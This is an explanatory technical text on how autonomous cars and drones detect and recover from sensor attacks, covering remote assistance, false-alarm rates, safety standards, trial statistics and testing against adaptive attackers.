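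Dropping the shared data also creates a direct risk. Suppose a wall beside a bend limits a car's own view to 12 m of road, while data from the car ahead extend it to 40 m. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 4 m/s², the highest speed from which the car can stop within its view falls from 16 to 8 m/s when it loses the shared data. Slowing from 16 to 8 m/s takes 32 m, including the reaction distance. For most of that distance, the car is going too fast to stop within the road it can see, so removing the attack has exposed it to a collision with anything hidden behind the wall.

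A safer rule is to let shared data slow the car down but never speed it up. The car approaches the bend at 8 m/s regardless of what others report, and it brakes earlier if they report an obstacle. It must also run a separate detector on its own sensor data, because false shared data could otherwise erase a vehicle that its sensors have found. False warnings can still make the car brake, and it gives up the higher speed on every trip. This seems acceptable at a blind bend, because a careful human driver would slow down there too.

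### What a remote human can contribute

A human may recognise a situation that the software can't interpret, such as an improvised road closure. Robotaxi companies distinguish remote assistance, in which a person gives advice, from remote driving, in which a person steers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's cars request information and can use or reject the answer. The human might suggest a path round an obstacle, but the car still controls its steering and braking and decides when to give way. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes a similar division for Aurora's driverless trucks, which carry out a suggestion only if they find a safe way to do so.

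Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 ms for its US centres and 250 ms for those abroad. At 20 m/s, a car travels 3 m and 5 m in those times. Reading the situation and entering an answer take much longer. In a letter published with Interiano's, Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, during which the car keeps driving and often solves the problem itself. At 20 m/s, the car would travel 100 m during a five-second exchange. Waymo also says in the letter that the requests aren't meant to help with real-time collision avoidance.

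Other companies report similar transmission delays. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) gives average one-way delays of 100 to 300 ms, with worst cases of 333 ms at Zoox and 500 ms at May Mobility. Tesla allows remote driving at up to 10 mph (4.5 m/s). None of the seven companies would disclose how often humans help their cars, so outsiders can't judge how much the cars depend on that help.

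The car's ability to reject remote advice is a useful protection, but it can fail. The senator's office cites a federal investigation into an incident in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after receiving wrong information from a remote worker. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the car and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together. That is a better test than asking which of them was formally in control, particularly when an attack has weakened the car's ability to check the advice.

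Remote help is most valuable after a perception attack that fools the car but not a person. For example, a printed patch that hides a lorry from a neural network may look to a remote assistant like an odd poster on a lorry. But if the attack blurs the camera or replaces its images, the assistant receives the same bad data as the car. The assistant also cannot tell directly from the video whether a GPS position is wrong by one metre. The assistant should therefore be allowed to approve a cautious route, but not to declare an isolated sensor trustworthy without further evidence.

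The link can't be the only fallback, because an attacker may jam it or strike many cars at once. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43, and requests piled up quickly during the San Francisco blackout. Interiano says that if nobody answers, an Aurora truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars are also designed to pull over without a connection. After a sensor attack, the car has to make this stop with its remaining trusted sensors, so it should plan the stop before it asks for help.

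Remote assistance may not be enough even when the link works. According to Blasting News (2026), a Waymo car got stuck in slow traffic near a fire on a Californian motorway despite remote assistance. A police officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call.

### When the car may finish its trip

A quiet minute after an alarm isn't enough to justify driving to the destination. The car needs positive evidence on four points:

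- The diagnosis explains the false data, and the remaining sources have agreed for longer than the longest known detection delay.
- At least one of those sources is independent of the others, so that the same attack is unlikely to have corrupted them all.
- The trusted functions support every part of the remaining route at a speed suitable for its traffic.
- The car could still make a controlled stop if it lost one more sensor.

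The last condition matters because attackers can switch from one sensor to another. A car that meets the first three conditions but depends entirely on one camera should use its remaining time to reach a good stopping place.

The distance to a stopping place also matters, so the next table uses invented figures to extend the earlier comparison between driving on and stopping to several possible stopping places. Suppose, as before, that an accident causes 100 units of harm and that the risk of one in degraded mode is r per kilometre.

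| Where the car stops | Distance | Harm from stopping there | Total if r is 1 in 10,000 | Total if r is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live motorway lane | 0 km | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Shoulder | 0.5 km | 1 | 1.005 | 1.0005 |
| Quiet side street | 4 km | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.104 |
| Destination | 30 km | 0 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Stopping in the side street is the best choice at the higher risk, and finishing the trip is best at the lower one. The two options break even at about one accident in 26,000 km. Stopping immediately in the motorway lane is far worse in both cases, so driving on for a few kilometres can be right even if the car isn't fit to finish the trip.

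The car can't measure r during an attack, so its designers have to determine it beforehand for each combination of remaining sensors. A rate measured in normal driving doesn't apply. If they have no rate for the sensors still working after an attack, the car should head for the nearest good stopping place instead of its destination.

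## How reliable recovery must be and how it is tested

Designers can't decide how far a car may drive after an attack unless they know how often its recovery fails. Recovery succeeds only if the detector notices the attack, does so while there is still time to act, and the manoeuvre then works. With invented figures, the chance of success is

```
P(success) = P(detected) × P(in time, if detected) × P(manoeuvre works, if in time)
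           = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95
           = 0.81
```

Out of 1,000 attacks, the detector misses 50 and reports 95 too late, and the manoeuvre fails in another 43, so the system recovers from about 81%. Late alarms cause the most failures, so timing is the best factor to improve. Halving the late alarms raises the recovery rate from 0.81 to 0.86, while halving either of the other kinds of failure raises it only to 0.83. Even if the detector missed no attacks and the manoeuvre never failed, the rate couldn't exceed 0.90 if the same share of alarms still came too late.

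The second and third factors are conditional, so designers can't measure each separately and multiply the results. Suppose the manoeuvre works 99% of the time when the car has drifted less than 20 cm, but 80% when it has drifted further. Testers who start every run near the lane centre will measure 99%. If half of the real alarms come after a larger drift, the true figure is about 90%.

Testers can find the weak factor by removing one part of the system at a time. *SpecGuard* (2024) did this for drones and small ground vehicles. After an alarm, the system reconstructs the vehicle's state from its good sensors, and a learned recovery policy takes over the controls. With both parts, 92.1% of simulated missions under attack succeeded. Success fell to 45.8% when the normal controller replaced the recovery policy, and was similarly low when the recovery policy ran without the reconstructed state.

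### How rare false alarms have to be

A detector that checks its data ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the car has one about every 2.8 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would have 3,600 a day. To get down to one false alarm per 10,000 hours of driving, or one a day for the whole fleet, the rate per check must be about 3 in a billion:

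```
1 / (36,000 × 10,000) = 2.8 × 10⁻⁹
```

Even then, most alarms would probably be false. If a car were attacked once every million hours and detected 95% of attacks, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one.

Requiring two suspicious checks in a row may not be enough to reach such a low rate, because consecutive checks are rarely independent. A pothole, a tunnel or low sun usually disturbs several checks in a row, and many detectors reuse most of the same data from one check to the next. If the checks were independent, a rate of one in 100,000 would become one in 10 billion, and the car would have a false alarm every 278,000 hours. If a second suspicious check instead follows the first half the time, the car has a false alarm about every 5.6 hours, 50,000 times as often.

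The tolerable rate of false alarms also depends on how much disruption each one causes. In Dash and colleagues' attack-free drone simulations in wind, needless recoveries delayed missions by more than 10% on average with the simpler diagnosis methods and by about 1% with DeLorean. *SpecGuard* deliberately triggered its recovery policy in 500 attack-free missions, and the drone broke none of its 12 mission rules, such as staying 5 m from obstacles. A version trained for comparison, which earned a point for each rule it obeyed, had a violation rate of about 25%. A car that responds mildly to false alarms can tolerate far more of them than one that stops in its lane.

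### Why failure-rate targets do not fit attacks

Functional safety already has numerical targets. ISO 26262 assigns each hazard an integrity level from A to D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the people involved could avoid it. At level D, the strictest, the usual target is for random hardware failures to violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. Engineers calculate this rate from component failure data.

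These targets work because large numbers of similar parts wear out at fairly stable rates. The standard sets no such rate for software errors, which don't arise from wear, and calls for careful development methods instead.

Attacks have no natural rate. A car model might go five years without an attack and then suffer thousands in a month because somebody has published a tool. Rarity also gives less protection against attacks than against random faults. Suppose one camera image in a billion makes a car's software miss a pedestrian. At ten images a second, chance would produce such an image about once in 28,000 hours, but an attacker who learns to make one can produce it whenever a pedestrian steps into the road.

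Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles published in 2021, manufacturers rate how much damage an attack could do and how feasible it is, rather than estimating an attack rate. Feasibility depends on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment the attacker would need. The two ratings together give a risk level, and the manufacturer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. If a GPS attack that once needed a laboratory becomes possible with a cheap radio, the risk rises even though the car hasn't changed.

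UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It sets no universal pass mark for driving performance. Developers must also monitor the product in use for signs that a claim in the safety case is wrong. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers following it must set safety requirements for the AI components, control the data used to train and test them, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable.

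None of these documents gives a numerical target for recovery after an attack. Designers can still set their own if they state the conditions, such as "If an attacker shifts the GPS position by up to 50 m and leaves the other sensors alone, the car stays in its lane at least 99.9% of the time." This target fits into a safety case and can be tested, unlike "Recovery fails less than once in 100 million hours," which isn't testable for attacks. The cybersecurity analysis then has to show how hard it would be for an attacker to shift the position further or interfere with other sensors.

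### How many trials a claim needs

If recovery fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 trials, this is just under 5%. A system that fails more than 0.1% of the time would therefore get through all 3,000 trials without a failure less than one time in 20, which is what engineers mean when they claim a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, n trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

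If failures occur, the same claim needs more trials.

| Failures observed | Trials needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

By the same rule, supporting the hardware target for level D through driving alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or 82 years for the fleet of 1,000 cars. Supporting a rate of one false alarm in 10,000 hours is more realistic because it would take 30,000 hours without a false alarm, or three days for the same fleet.

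The next table applies the calculation to published results. The last column gives the highest failure rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence, assuming the trials were independent.

| Test | Failures | Possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| AD², false alarms on clean images | 0 of 1,780 | 0.17% |
| SpecGuard, collisions in simulation | 0 of 1,200 | 0.25% |
| SpecGuard, broken rules after false alarms | 0 of 500 | 0.6% |
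| SpecGuard, recovery of a real ground vehicle | 0 of 20 | 14% |
| SpecGuard, recovery of a real drone | 2 of 20 | 28% |

The 0.17% rate in the first result is low, but at ten checks a second it would still mean about one false alarm a minute. The evidence is weaker still because Sahu and colleagues took all their test images at one-second intervals from a single simulated route, and consecutive images of the same street aren't independent trials.

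Trials also provide little evidence about attacks that nobody tried. Three thousand repetitions of the same GPS shift on the same road mostly repeat one experiment. In the main *SpecGuard* tests, each attack targeted one type of sensor, and 13.5% of the attacks made the vehicle break a rule. When the researchers attacked the GPS and gyroscopes together in 600 missions, the figure rose to 24%. More trials of the original attacks would have made the 13.5% estimate more precise but would not have revealed the weakness to combined attacks.

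### One method, two very different results

Recovery depends as much on the surroundings as on the attack. *SpecGuard* retested several earlier recovery methods, including DeLorean, the virtual sensors of Choi and colleagues, and PID-Piper, an older recovery controller. The next table compares the share of successful missions in those tests with the results that Dash and colleagues had published for attacks on one type of sensor. In an overt attack, the attacker does not try to hide from the detector.

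| Method | Dash and colleagues | *SpecGuard*, overt attacks | *SpecGuard*, stealthy attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual sensors | 64% | 37.5–46% | 35% |
| PID-Piper | 100% | 37.5–46% | 40% |
| DeLorean | 100% | about 46% | 43% |

Part of the difference comes from how success was defined. Dash and colleagues accepted a drone that ended within 10 m of its destination, while *SpecGuard* required 5 m. But this can't explain most of the difference. In the new tests, 81% of DeLorean's failed recoveries, or about 44% of all its missions, ended in a collision. Even if every other failed mission had passed under the 10 m rule, the success rate would have risen only to about 56%.

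Obstacles are a more likely cause. The DeLorean tests had none, whereas the new tests simulated ten kinds of surroundings, including streets with high-rise buildings. A drone that strays 8 m can still finish its mission in an open field but may crash between buildings.

The comparison may favour SpecGuard, because its developers chose the tests and trained its policy in the same simulator. But the same group also built DeLorean and PID-Piper, so they are less likely to have used those two methods carelessly. The researchers also trained a policy in suburban surroundings and tested it among high-rise buildings. The rate of broken rules was 14%, close to the original 13.5%, so the policy doesn't seem to depend heavily on familiar surroundings. No independent team has confirmed the ranking yet, but the drop in DeLorean's score is a good reason to distrust any success rate measured without obstacles.

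### Simulation, testbeds, full vehicles and proofs

Burbano and colleagues surveyed 14 recovery methods and recorded how each had been evaluated. Twelve were tested in simulation, seven had a formal proof and four were tested on a physical testbed. Only one had both a proof and a physical test.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of runs, including ones that end in a crash | Only as accurate as its model of tyres, sensors and traffic |
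| Small testbed | Real motors, delays and sensor noise | Low speed and weight |
| Full vehicle | Real brakes, tyres and road | Expensive and dangerous, so few runs |
| Formal proof | Covers every case that meets its assumptions | No guarantee if an assumption is false |

Physical tests are scarce for practical reasons. *SpecGuard* was tested in more than 18,000 simulated missions but only 20 on each real vehicle, because tests in public places needed elaborate safety precautions. Small vehicles are safer but can't reproduce everything that matters on a road. At the same deceleration, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 400 times the braking distance of a small one travelling at 1 m/s.

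Tests on full-size cars mostly cover single parts, such as the monitors that Aslam and colleagues tested in a car park. A complete test would attack a moving car and check whether the car detected the attack and reached a safe place. It would need a closed track and a safety driver with independent brakes, and it could cover only a few attacks.

Even a test on a real vehicle may use a simulated attack. In the *SpecGuard* experiments, software added false values between the sensors and the control loop, for example a GPS shift of 1 to 50 m. This tests the response to a chosen false reading, but not whether a real transmitter could produce that reading. A real attack might be less precise or have extra effects, such as making the receiver lose its signal. The paper reports that the earlier defences it compares were also tested with attacks simulated in software.

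A proof can cover infinitely many attacks at once, which no number of simulations can do. But Burbano and colleagues found that, of the seven methods with a proof, five assume a linear model of the machine and only one handles nonlinear machines in general. A proof that assumes a linear model may hold for a car changing lanes gently on a dry road but fail once the tyres start to slide. Some of the proofs also require noise to stay within a fixed limit, and one assumes there is no noise.

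Proof, simulation and vehicle tests work best together. A proof can cover the basic manoeuvre, and simulation can then search for attacks or road conditions that break the proof's assumptions. A few tests on a full vehicle can check the simulator. If the simulator predicts that the car will stop 30 cm inside the lane line and the real car stops 50 cm beyond it, thousands of simulated successes are little evidence that the real car will recover safely.

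### No common measure of success

Burbano and colleagues found no standard metric for performance under attack. Papers on safety mainly show that the machine stays in its safe set. Papers on liveness need to show that it completes its task, and each defines completion differently. For example, Dash and colleagues count a drone that lands 8 m from its destination as a success, while *SpecGuard* counts it as a failure.

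A single success rate can also hide dangerous behaviour. A drone that flies through a no-fly zone and then lands 3 m from its destination has succeeded by both distance rules. *SpecGuard* therefore reports three measures: the share of intended rule violations that the attacks caused, the share of missions completed, and the delay. It also treats collisions and leaving the permitted area as critical violations, and it caused none, even in the missions it failed to complete. This is a clear improvement for drones, although a car would need different rules.

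Lu and colleagues want researchers to agree on a quantitative measure of how well recovery protects the machine and its surroundings. They suggest, for example, an upper limit on the distance from the safe set after recovery. This would distinguish a car that ends 10 cm over the lane line from one that ends 1.5 m over it, whereas a pass/fail test counts both as failures. For learned methods that can't guarantee such a limit, they suggest stating a probability instead.

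Shared software now makes comparisons easier. *CPSim* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a toolbox that includes several simulated machines, a range of published recovery methods, and attacks that shift, delay or replay sensor data. Researchers can add their own attacks and controllers, connect the toolbox to driving or drone simulators, or replace the simulated machine with a real one. Liu and colleagues write that there was previously no widely used toolbox for simulating security problems in such systems, and that the few simulators that dealt with attacks mostly left out defences.

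CPSim lets two teams run the same attack on the same machine, but each team still chooses the size of the attack, the detection delay and the definition of success. A true benchmark would fix all three, along with the surroundings, and report how often the machine entered the unsafe set, how long it took to reach the target set, whether it finished its mission and what harm false alarms caused. Driving research already has a similar measure, the CARLA driving score, which Sahu and colleagues used. Adding a fixed set of attacks to such a test would be a practical start.

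### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Even a good benchmark becomes less informative once attackers can study the defence. The detector in the opening example detected 95% of attacks. It might have a 95% chance of detecting any given attack, or it might always detect 19 kinds of attack out of 20 and never detect the twentieth. Ordinary tests give the same score in both cases, but in the second, an attacker who knows the detector will use the twentieth kind every time. The first factor then falls from 0.95 to zero, and the chance of recovery falls with it.

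The AD² tests left out such attackers, so the detector's perfect score doesn't show how it would perform against them. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks exist against detectors of this general type and cite a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten such detectors.

*SpecGuard* goes further by training the recovery policy against an adaptive attacker. A second learning program, the attack agent, chooses when to attack and how strongly. It gains reward when the recovery policy fails and loses reward when the policy succeeds. The two programs train together until neither improves much, which the researchers take as a sign that both have learned the best possible strategy.

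This conclusion is too strong. Two programs can stop improving against each other because neither has tried anything new. The attack agent also controls only timing and strength, so training can't reveal, for example, that attacking two sensors at once works better. The published success rates come from preset attacks in which the false value was constant or changed gradually. The trained policy handled those well, including stealthy ones, but the results don't show how it would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

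A stricter test would freeze the defence, give the attacker full knowledge of it and let a new attack program train against it. Testers could then report how often recovery succeeds for different amounts of attacker effort, such as 100, 10,000 and a million simulated attempts. A 90% recovery rate after a million attempts would be much more convincing than the same rate against preset attacks. The attacker must also stay within stated physical limits, since no defence can survive an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator.

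Those limits should not exclude the recovery system itself. Lu and colleagues point out that all the recovery papers they surveyed assume the recovery module is perfectly safe and works as designed. An attacker who can alter the stored checkpoints or the recovery policy would want the detector to raise an alarm, because the alarm would give the corrupted module control of the machine. Testers therefore need to attack the stored data, the switch between controllers and the recovery program, as well as the sensors.
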